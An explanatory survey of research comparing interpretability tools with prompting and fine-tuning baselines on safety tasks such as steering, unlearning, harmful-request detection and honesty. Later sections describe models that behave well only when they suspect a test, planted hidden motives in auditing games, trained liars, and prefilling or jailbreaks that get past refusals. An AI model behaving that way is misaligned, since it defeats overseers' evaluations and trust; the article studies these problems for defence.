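# Interpretability tools against black-box baselines on AI safety tasks

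## What is being compared, and what makes a comparison fair

Interpretability researchers study what a neural network computes between its input and its output. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, this means reading or altering the numbers inside the model. Much of this work is meant to improve safety by detecting harmful requests, finding goals a model hides from its developers, or suppressing a model's bad habit without damaging its other abilities. Researchers can also approach these tasks with simpler methods, such as asking the model, training it further, or showing its transcripts to a second model. Since late 2024, several research groups have tested both kinds of method on the same tasks and compared the results.

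A black-box method uses only a model's input and output text. A white-box method reads or changes the model's internals: its weights (numbers learned in training and then fixed), gradients (measures of how much a small change in one number would change the output) or activations. The baseline is the simpler method that a new tool must beat to count as an improvement.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them based on the preceding tokens. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Most of what it encodes never appears in the model's output. For example, activations may encode that a user sounds like a doctor, or which rhyme the model will use a line later, even if the model writes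 nothing about either.

### Tools that work on activations

The simplest white-box tool is the linear probe, a classifier with one weight for each entry of an activation. To spot harmful requests, a researcher gathers prompts with labels, runs them through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

score = σ(w · x + b)

comes out near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. Here x is the activation, w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy activation with two entries, (2, −1), weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. A probe that uses the whole vector in this way is "dense". It costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed x.

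Someone still has to choose the layer and decide how to handle a prompt with many tokens. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used only the last token's activation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, generally got their best results by taking the highest value across all tokens at layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

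A probe can find only what its labels describe. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network with two halves: an encoder that turns an activation x into a much longer list z, whose entries are the latents, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version, here in simpler notation:

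z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a sum of directions from a large dictionary, each multiplied by the strength of its latent. Training lowers this quantity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks, so every active latent increases the loss. Suppose two latents with strengths 2 and 1 leave an error of 0.5, and λ is 0.1. The loss is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A third latent of strength 0.5 that cut the error only to 0.48 would raise the loss to 0.48 + 0.35 = 0.83, so training discourages it. A newer variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k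 strongest latents.

Researchers hope that a latent which rarely fires will stand for one concept a person can name. To name the concept, they usually give a language model the passages on which the latent fires most strongly and ask for a description. One latent for Gemma 2 9B was labeled "mentions of living rooms". A sparse probe classifies with a small number of latents instead of the full activation. Kantamneni and colleagues kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear classifier on only those.

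SAEs lose some of the information in a model's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. A sparse probe therefore has less information to work with than a dense probe.

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour. The usual recipe takes the average activation over prompts that show some trait, subtracts the average over prompts that lack it, and adds the difference v back in while the model writes:

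x → x + α‖x‖ v/‖v‖

The factor α sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, ‖x‖. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such vectors to make Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 more or less inclined to suspect a test. The vectors came from the difference between its activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. A strength of 0.1 generally left the output coherent. One pair of prompts can be enough, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which reports that a single-pair vector gave the best result in similar work on an earlier Claude model. An SAE can also supply the vector, since each column of D is a direction.

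The logit lens applies a language model's unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer and lists the tokens that score highest. The model itself multiplies its last activation by this matrix to score every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. If a model in a guessing game must never write "tree", the word may still rank high in a middle layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that a middle layer may encode the same thing in a different form from the last layer.

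An activation oracle is a language model further trained to answer questions in English about an activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put placeholder tokens before a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After an early layer, they rescale the activation being studied to the length of the oracle's own activation at each placeholder, then add the two. They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about another model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and guessing the 1 to 20 tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

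An activation oracle's correct answer can mislead, because the oracle may have reconstructed the surrounding text from the activation and answered from that text, as any reader of the text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this "text inversion". It is one form of a wider worry that a white-box tool may only repeat what prompting reveals. Oracles can also invent answers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their own oracles' scores by as much as 10%.

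A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question about it. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a few paragraphs of text. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the recovery is close. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure closeness as the share of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The objective doesn't require the text to be true or even legible, and in early runs without a warm-up on summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while the score rose. The finished explanations still contain invented details, typically on the right theme, such as a king of the right dynasty whom the source never mentions. An NLA also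 generates roughly 500 tokens per activation, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

### The baselines

Prompting is the baseline that takes the least effort. The investigator tells the model to be honest, or asks it outright whether a message is harmful. The prompt may include a few solved examples, which is called few-shot prompting. In prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which often gets an answer to a question the model would refuse if asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues include a similar baseline that starts the user's message with words like "The secret is..." and lets the model finish it.

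Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the desired behaviour. It changes the weights, so it isn't strictly a black-box method, but it doesn't require inspecting or understanding activations, and researchers use it as an ordinary baseline in comparisons.

For detection tasks, the black-box baselines are a text classifier, which is a model trained on labelled text to sort it into classes, and a language model prompted to act as a judge. The judge can be hard to beat. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that, in all the research its author knew of on telling true statements from false ones, asking the model itself with a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong baseline. Judges also grade the results of many experiments, and their accuracy as graders needs a separate check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 186 NLA explanations by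 hand and agreed with their automatic grader on 97%.

### Three groups

The methods can be grouped by what a person gets from them. Text-only methods include prompting, prefilling, text classifiers and judges, and fine-tuning belongs with them for practical purposes. Classifiers trained on activations, mainly dense linear probes, are white-box but return only a score. Steering vectors made from contrasting prompts are similar to these probes because they too are directions that work whether or not anyone understands them. SAE latents with their descriptions, the logit lens, activation oracles and NLAs give a person something to read.

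Some researchers count linear probes as interpretability tools and others count them as baselines, and this choice can change the result of a comparison. Google DeepMind treats probes as part of working with model internals, while *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* excludes probes used only as classifiers, because they involve no human understanding. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.95, a black-box judge 0.92 and a sparse probe 0.85. White-box methods come first, but interpretability comes last if the linear probe counts as a baseline.

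### Two ways of keeping score

Most detection results in this literature are given as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a classifier scores three harmful prompts, about breaking into a house (0.9), a threatening letter (0.7) and a forged prescription (0.4), and three harmless ones, about killing a computer process (0.6), baking bread (0.3) and translating a poem (0.1). The house and letter prompts each score higher than all three harmless prompts, and the prescription prompt scores higher than all but the computer process prompt. The harmful prompt therefore has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

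AUROC depends only on how a monitor ranks prompts, so it can be computed without choosing an alarm threshold. This makes methods easier to compare, but it can also make a monitor look better than it is. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, a monitor that flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones.

For investigations, the measure is uplift, which is how much more often the same investigator succeeds with a tool than without it. The standard setting is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model organism, a model with a deliberately planted flaw, and investigators who do not know the flaw try to find it. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI agents with an NLA identified such a model's hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, and agents without one did so in under 3%, an uplift of more than nine percentage points.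 Uplift also depends on what else the investigator can use. None of those agents could see the model's training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search the part of the data that held the planted documents, search alone did well and the NLA added nothing.

### Conditions of a fair test

The task has to make sense to someone who has never heard of interpretability. Smith and colleagues adopted this rule for their own experiments, and *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues for it at length. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, but "find the circuit that implements this behaviour" does not, because only an interpretability method could attempt it. One reason for the rule is that explanations can look convincing without being informative. The essay's main example is the saliency map, a picture of which parts of an image mattered to a classifier.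 In a 2018 test, an untrained network with random weights produced maps that looked just as convincing.

The interpretability tool and the black-box baselines should work from the same data. A researcher who builds an honesty tool from a set of examples should also build baselines by putting those examples into a prompt and by fine-tuning on them. The test data also matters. Many comparisons test out of distribution, meaning on a different kind of data from the training set, such as harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals) that the training set lacked. A method that has only memorised quirks of the training set will fail such a test.

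Budgets should match too, which is hard because a budget includes the number of tries. If someone builds probes from a hundred SAEs and reports whichever does best on the test set, the result is partly luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". They gave the baseline side five types of classifier with ten settings each, picked the winner on separate validation data, and only then looked at its test score. Next they added SAE probes to the pool and repeated the selection. The difference between the two test scores measures how much SAEs help a practitioner who has to choose a method without seeing test results. The compute used to train the SAE is harder to account for. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, but the same SAE can be reused for any number of tasks.

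The condition that fails most quietly is the tuning of the baseline. Suppose a team builds a sparse probe for harmful requests, tests it on 100 prompts, and gets 88 right. For comparison they ask a language model "Is this harmful?" and it gets 74. The paper reports a gain of 14 points. Then a reader spends an afternoon on the prompt, adds a definition of harm and four worked examples, and gets 91. Nothing about the probe has changed, and the gain has gone. (The reader has not shown that prompting is better, either: on 100 prompts, a gap of three is well within chance.)

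*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* advises researchers to beat the best baseline that exists, which may not be the best one they know. It gives the example of SHIFT, a method its author helped develop for training a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses' when every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman. SHIFT finds the units inside the model that seem to track gender and switches them off. The team compared it with the one reasonable rival they could think of. The author later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and then training as usual is a competitive method, and it doesn't require looking inside the model.

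How much a tool must win by is debatable. Smith and colleagues would have been encouraged by an SAE that came close to the baseline, provided it solved the task in a really different way. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* raises a more basic objection, about the choice of task. It argues that when a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect, ordinary machine learning will nearly always win: "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." On that view, a comparison on such a behaviour can be fair and still reveal little about interpretability, which has its best chance of winning where the right data are impractical to collect. The essay's example is a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays in which every sick patient comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another. The detector will learn to recognise the hospital, and collecting better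 data might mean moving sick people between the two.

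## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning, from January 2025

Steering and prompting both change a model's behavior without retraining it, so developers will often have to choose between them. Early steering benchmarks covered few methods and small, artificial tasks. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors, SAE latents, prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts. Prompting performed best and SAEs performed far worse, and several later papers on SAE steering respond to that result.

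### How AxBench scores a steered answer

The team used two layers each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open Google models. They took their concepts from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models. The website Neuronpedia lists a short description of each latent, usually written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling". Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of the four layers. Every concept in the benchmark is therefore the label of an existing latent, which ought to favour SAEs if the labels are accurate.

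Each concept came with 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive half by working the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The negative half consists of Gemma's answers to instructions unrelated to the concept. The team trained the supervised methods on these examples. The SAE needed none, because the team only had to look up the latent whose label matched the concept.

In the detection task, a method scores passages for whether they contain the concept. Some test passages use a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only match words. In the steering task, Gemma answers ten everyday instructions per concept while the method tries to make the answers include the concept. Wu and colleagues ran each steering method at 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for each concept, and reported the score on the other five. For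 the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept even where it "seems out of context", and the team put that prompt before each instruction.

A language model then judges each answer and gives 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it responds to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

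score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If the rating for concept, instruction or fluency is 0, the overall score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reused this scoring in *Steering LLMs?*. They amplified an "alcohol" latent in Gemma-2-9B and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. When they amplified a "China" latent and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction, so the score was 0, whereas an ordinary average would have been 1.

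### What AxBench found

The table gives the main results. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE, with ties counting as half. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small add-on to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations instead.

| Method | Steering, Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 / 20) | Steering, Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 / 31) | Win rate against SAE | Detection AUROC |
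|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 / 0.731 | 1.075 / 1.072 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 / 0.722 | 0.777 / 0.764 | 89.0% | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.637 / 0.714 | – | 88.8% | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 / 0.641 | 0.602 / 0.580 | 82.5% | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 / 0.509 | 0.630 / 0.401 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.297 / 0.178 | 0.322 / 0.158 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.177 / 0.151 | 0.191 / 0.140 | 50% | 0.695 |
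| SAE latent chosen with labelled data | 0.166 / 0.132 | 0.186 / 0.143 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 / 0.091 | 0.108 / 0.099 | 43.0% | 0.940 |

An answer scores at least 1 if it gets no zero for fluency, responsiveness or use of the concept. The SAE averaged 0.165 over the four settings, so at most about one SAE-steered answer in six met all three criteria even minimally. Prompting improved from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE's scores hardly changed. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but better instruction-following may well continue to help prompting more than SAE steering.

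The simple activation methods do well on detection. The difference of averages (the usual steering vector), the linear probe and ReFT-r1 all score about 0.94, with no statistically significant difference between them, slightly ahead of a language model that rates each passage directly. But a classifier that uses only counts of individual words reaches 0.914, which suggests that much of the task is spotting vocabulary in text written by GPT-4o mini.

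A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it. Choosing the SAE latent with labelled training data instead of by its description raised the SAE's detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but that latent steered no better than the one with the matching label. The difference is larger for the linear probe, which detects concepts about as well as any method in the table but is among the worst at steering.

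ReFT-r1, the team's own method, tries to learn one direction that does both. It starts with a vector w and gives each token's activation h a detection score:

a = ReLU(h · w)

During training it averages the k highest scores in the passage, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to every activation:

h → h + (average of the k highest scores) × w

Training then adjusts w so that the steered model assigns a high probability to the positive example answers. A penalty on the scores outside the top k keeps detection scores low on most tokens. If w recognises the concept but doesn't cause it, the answers stay improbable, and if w causes the concept but doesn't score highly on the right text, little of it is added. Generating the data costs about $0.008 per concept. ReFT-r1 was the only steering method that came near the fine-tuning baselines, and it nearly matched prompting at one layer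 of the smaller model. But it gives a researcher one labelled direction for each concept they already had in mind, so it is closer to a very small fine-tune than to a dictionary that could reveal something unexpected.

Wu and colleagues attribute the SAE's poor results partly to the latents' descriptions, which tend to focus on single words and miss broader ideas. They also tried clamping, which fixes a latent at a chosen value instead of adding its direction, and is the method used in most of Anthropic's steering work. Clamping did worse than addition, averaging 0.088.

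### Did AxBench use the wrong latents?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that how well SAE latents steer a model depends on which latents are chosen. They distinguish latents that respond to patterns in the input from those that push particular words into the output, and find that few do both. One latent at layer 8 activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a layer 22 latent that promotes the word "hair" produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", which is closer to the intended effect of steering towards hair.

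Arad and colleagues find the useful latents without labelled data. They apply the logit lens to a latent's direction and keep the 20 words it most promotes. They then run the model once on the neutral words "In my experience," with the latent turned up, and look at the highest-ranked of those 20 words. The latent's output score is roughly the probability that this word gains. The "hair" latent scored 0.808 and the "primary" latent about 0.000005. Latents with high output scores are mostly in the last third of the network.

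Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The SAE scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, against 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. The filter accounts for only part of this improvement, which the abstract describes as two- to threefold. Without the filter, their rerun scored 0.293 and 0.387, and they attributed the difference from the original benchmark to different sampled instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with that unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

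The filtered score also covers only concepts whose latent passed the filter, while the scores for prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all the concepts. A cut-off of 0.01 already discarded about 60% of the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled from across the network, and the best AxBench scores needed the stricter cut-off of 0.1. The filtered SAE offers no way to steer toward a concept whose latent fails. Even with the advantage of this selection, the SAE reached about half of prompting's score. It beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and lost to it at layer 20. The paper puts the SAE's layer 20 score at 90.7% of the best rival's, which fits a comparison with LoRA's 0.602, not with ReFT-r1's higher 0.630.

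Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the latents. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users had tagged each post by topic. For every latent, they measured how often it fired in each post and looked for the best-matching tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 occurrences and latents with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with each latent and judged the answers against the new label.

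For several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. It did not beat prompting, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The comparison with LoRA is also loose, because the LoRA figure is for the original AxBench concepts, while the SAE was steering towards plain topics like baseball. Prompting also scored higher on the plainer labels, and LoRA might well have too. On the concept score alone, the SAE nearly matched prompting. The remaining difference is mostly in the rest of the answer, which fits the paper's description of latent steering as "controlled damage".

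The supervision is inexpensive, since the tags already exist and most forums take under a day on a single high-end GPU. The larger limitation is coverage, because the method needs a tagged collection of text in which the concept is common and an SAE with a latent for it. It also requires labels, whereas SAEs first appealed to researchers because they need none. The method did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with the available SAEs.

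Jørgensen and Hansen also criticise AxBench itself. They suggest that Wu and colleagues used a single steering strength for all latents, but the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this can't explain the low scores. Their complaint about the judge is better founded. The judge gave a concept score of 0 when a "cavalry" latent led the model to write about a hungry horse, and another 0 when a "Spain" latent produced code with a comment in Spanish. Errors like these add noise to every method's score. A small trial with Danish students found no clear sign that the judge favours one method over another.

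### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

If latents with clear meanings also steered the model well, researchers could choose SAEs by how interpretable they are. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 SAEs that they trained on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which new passages would activate it. To measure steering, they followed the AxBench procedure with 100 latents per SAE.

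They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which measures how often the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steers better. A τ of 1 means it always does, −1 means it never does, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. They found a τ of 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and was absent or reversed among those with hundreds of latents active per token.

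Wang and colleagues also propose a way to pick latents. They amplify one latent and measure how much the model's confidence in its likeliest next word changes, in either direction. Choosing latents with large changes raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for the output score of Arad and colleagues. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the score from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255 for the output score. The paper reports an average advantage of 52.52% over the output score, but this is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the unselected SAE. Dividing the scores directly gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models. The procedure also tries several groups of latents and keeps the one that steers best, so some of the gain may come from that selection.

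Among the latents that survived this selection, τ fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. So an SAE's readability barely predicts how well its best latents steer. One likely reason is that a concept is often spread over several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by their statistical scores is suboptimal for steering, and that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a linear probe tend to steer about equally well.

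All these experiments ask a cooperative model to mention a topic. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train chat models to follow prompts. That advantage is a good reason for someone choosing a method to use a prompt. The objection matters more for safety, where the model may be unable or unwilling to do what the prompt asks.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

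One such task is unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. A prompt can tell a model not to discuss pathogens, but a jailbreak can still extract the knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to do better by suppressing SAE latents. They tested two small Gemma models on WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. That left 172 questions for the first model, gemma-2b-it.

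The researchers looked for latents that fired often on bioweapons-related text and rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever a chosen latent fired, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number. Setting it to zero had no effect. They tested one latent, which tracked evolution and natural selection, on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. With the latent at zero, the model still gave the right answer, A, with a probability above 0.99. The probability began to fall when they set the latent to between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model was just as sure of the wrong answer, C. The change held for 19 of the 24 orderings of the options.

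The baseline was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the weights at three layers to scramble activations on dangerous text and keep activations on ordinary text unchanged. On gemma-2-2b-it, RMU and the SAE intervention could remove similar amounts of WMDP-bio knowledge. The SAE intervention did more damage to performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions in subjects such as history and geography, but it appeared to disturb the prediction of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAE training or their way of intervening would need a large change to match fine-tuning.

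Farrell and colleagues also checked whether the latents' meaning mattered by keeping the original triggers but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen latents. Unlearning dropped sharply on gemma-2-2b-it but not on gemma-2b-it, which suggests that in gemma-2b-it the intervention worked mainly by disrupting the computation whenever biology came up. In both models the knowledge remains in the weights, so the method could only protect a model that outsiders reach through a company's servers. RMU doesn't cleanly remove knowledge either, since earlier work that Farrell and colleagues cite recovered a good part of what was lost by deleting a single direction from the activations. Later papers on SAE unlearning include *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

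### Models that suspect a test

The case for steering over prompting is strongest when the model has reason to doubt the prompt. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested. A safety team could write "this is a real conversation with a real user" at the top of the prompt, but real users hardly ever write that, so the model may take it as further evidence of a test. A steering vector shifts the activations associated with suspecting a test without adding any text for the model to doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such vectors for Claude Opus 4.6 from a matched pair of prompts.

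Steering away a model's suspicion that it is being observed works only if the vector captures that suspicion and not something correlated with it. In AxBench, directions that detected a concept well often steered badly, and stronger steering made answers follow the instruction less. If a steered model behaves worse, the team has to show that steering revealed how the model acts when unobserved and didn't simply impair it. Steering the model equally far along a random direction is an obvious control.

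### Making dishonest models honest

It might seem that a model trained to lie would also ignore a prompt asking for the truth. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested this at Anthropic on a suite of models that state things they believe to be false. The best techniques they studied were fine-tuning on general examples of honest behaviour and prompts that encourage honesty, neither of which requires reading or changing an activation. According to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, the fine-tuning raised honest answers from 27% to 65% across five settings. Simply asking a model afterwards whether its own statement was a lie gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. (Honesty steering has since turned up in AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, as a tool for auditing agents.)

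So dishonesty alone doesn't make prompting useless. The models in this suite were still mostly cooperative and could identify their lies when asked in a separate question. A model that lied strategically and kept its story consistent would be a harder case, and a method that doesn't need the model's cooperation would be more useful there. These results don't show how well prompting would work on such a model.

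The test models themselves may also be misleading. Casademunt and colleagues (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which nobody had trained to lie for an experiment. These models often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests because their developers trained them to censor these topics. They occasionally answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that models trained to lie often do not meet the basic requirement of verifiably believing the opposite of what they say. They therefore built 13 reasoning models and checked the hidden belief in each model's written reasoning. Without such a check, when a method fails to make a model honest, it is unclear whether the method is weak or the model never believed anything different from what it said.

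## Detecting harmful intent and other known concepts with sparse autoencoders, October 2024 to March 2025

Detection seemed to suit SAEs better than steering, because a latent only has to fire on the concept. AxBench's detection test was too easy to show whether this was true, since counting individual words nearly matched the best methods. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three research teams ran harder tests, each using the same labelled examples for SAE probes and dense probes.

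### Why researchers expected sparse probes to win

A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights. With a few thousand training prompts, many different settings of those weights will separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and some of them rely on accidents of how the prompts were collected. For example, if the harmful prompts are blunt commands and the harmless ones are polite posts from a help forum, a probe that mostly measures politeness will do well on new prompts from the same two sources but miss harmful requests that are phrased politely.

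Smith and colleagues divide the patterns a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern found only in the training examples, and more data removes it. A spurious correlation, like the politeness, also holds in a test set drawn from the same sources, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal it. True signal still predicts the concept in data from other sources.

They expected a sparse probe to rely on real signs of harmful intent more than on accidental cues. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and some typical signs of a user trying to do harm, and that an SAE would have a latent or a small cluster of latents for each. A probe limited to 16 latents has only 16 weights and a constant to fit, so it has little room to use thousands of faint accidental cues. Kantamneni and colleagues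 made a similar argument about scarce data. Twenty examples are too few to fit 3,584 weights reliably, but they might be enough to pick out the right latent. Kantamneni and colleagues knew that an SAE loses information, but they hoped that in hard conditions the benefit of starting from its latents would outweigh the loss.

Smith and colleagues pointed out a gap in the argument only after seeing their results. Politeness is also a concept, like danger, and an SAE may well have a latent for it. If the politeness latent separates the training classes better than the danger latent does, a procedure that selects latents on the training data will select the politeness latent.

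### Anthropic's classifiers for biological misuse

The first of the three tests gave SAEs a small advantage. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues presented preliminary work in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* on separating harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless prompts. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set they call "human". They ran the test on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents. They had trained both SAEs on data with extra biology text so that the dictionaries would cover the subject in more detail.

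The SAE classifiers' performance depended on how Bricken and colleagues handled prompts with many tokens. They used either the last token's latents alone or max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, the SAE classifiers matched or slightly beat the dense probes on the synthetic sets. On the human set, the dense probes were slightly ahead for Claude 3 Sonnet, and for the small model the last token alone worked better than pooling. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why, but they suggested that max-pooling may overfit the synthetic data because it leaves about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt for the classifier to use.

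The result that best fits the hypothesis came from a test set of prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or rewritten in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The SAE classifier scored an AUROC of 0.96 and the dense probe 0.90, a bigger gap than on the untranslated prompts. In one example, a student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The dense probe's classification changed when the question was written in text-message shorthand, but the SAE classifier correctly called both versions harmless.

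Another experiment suggests that the SAE missed relevant information. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on only the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. It did about as well as the classifiers trained on the latents or on the full activations, but it should have done badly if the latents had captured everything relevant to biological weapons. Combining the residual classifier's predictions with the latents closed the gap to the dense probe in cases where the latents alone had done worse.

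They did not investigate further, but they suggest a possible cause. The penalty on latent strength makes an SAE underestimate how strong its latents are. If a direction's true strength is 5 and the SAE gives it 4, the residual still contains that direction at strength 1, and a classifier can learn to scale it back up. If this is the cause, the SAE does represent the concept, but at too low a strength.

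Bricken and colleagues concluded that the dense probe is a strong baseline and may be preferable where performance matters most. The latents' clearer benefit was that people could read them, which helped the team find flaws in their synthetic data. Small decision trees built on latents were also easy to read, but they classified less well than the ordinary linear classifiers.

### 113 datasets and a pool of baselines

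Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on a wider range of subjects, using 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. Some questions are simple, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, while others are hard even for people, such as whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. The test sets had 1,945 examples on average. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, where the baselines did best, and the team repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

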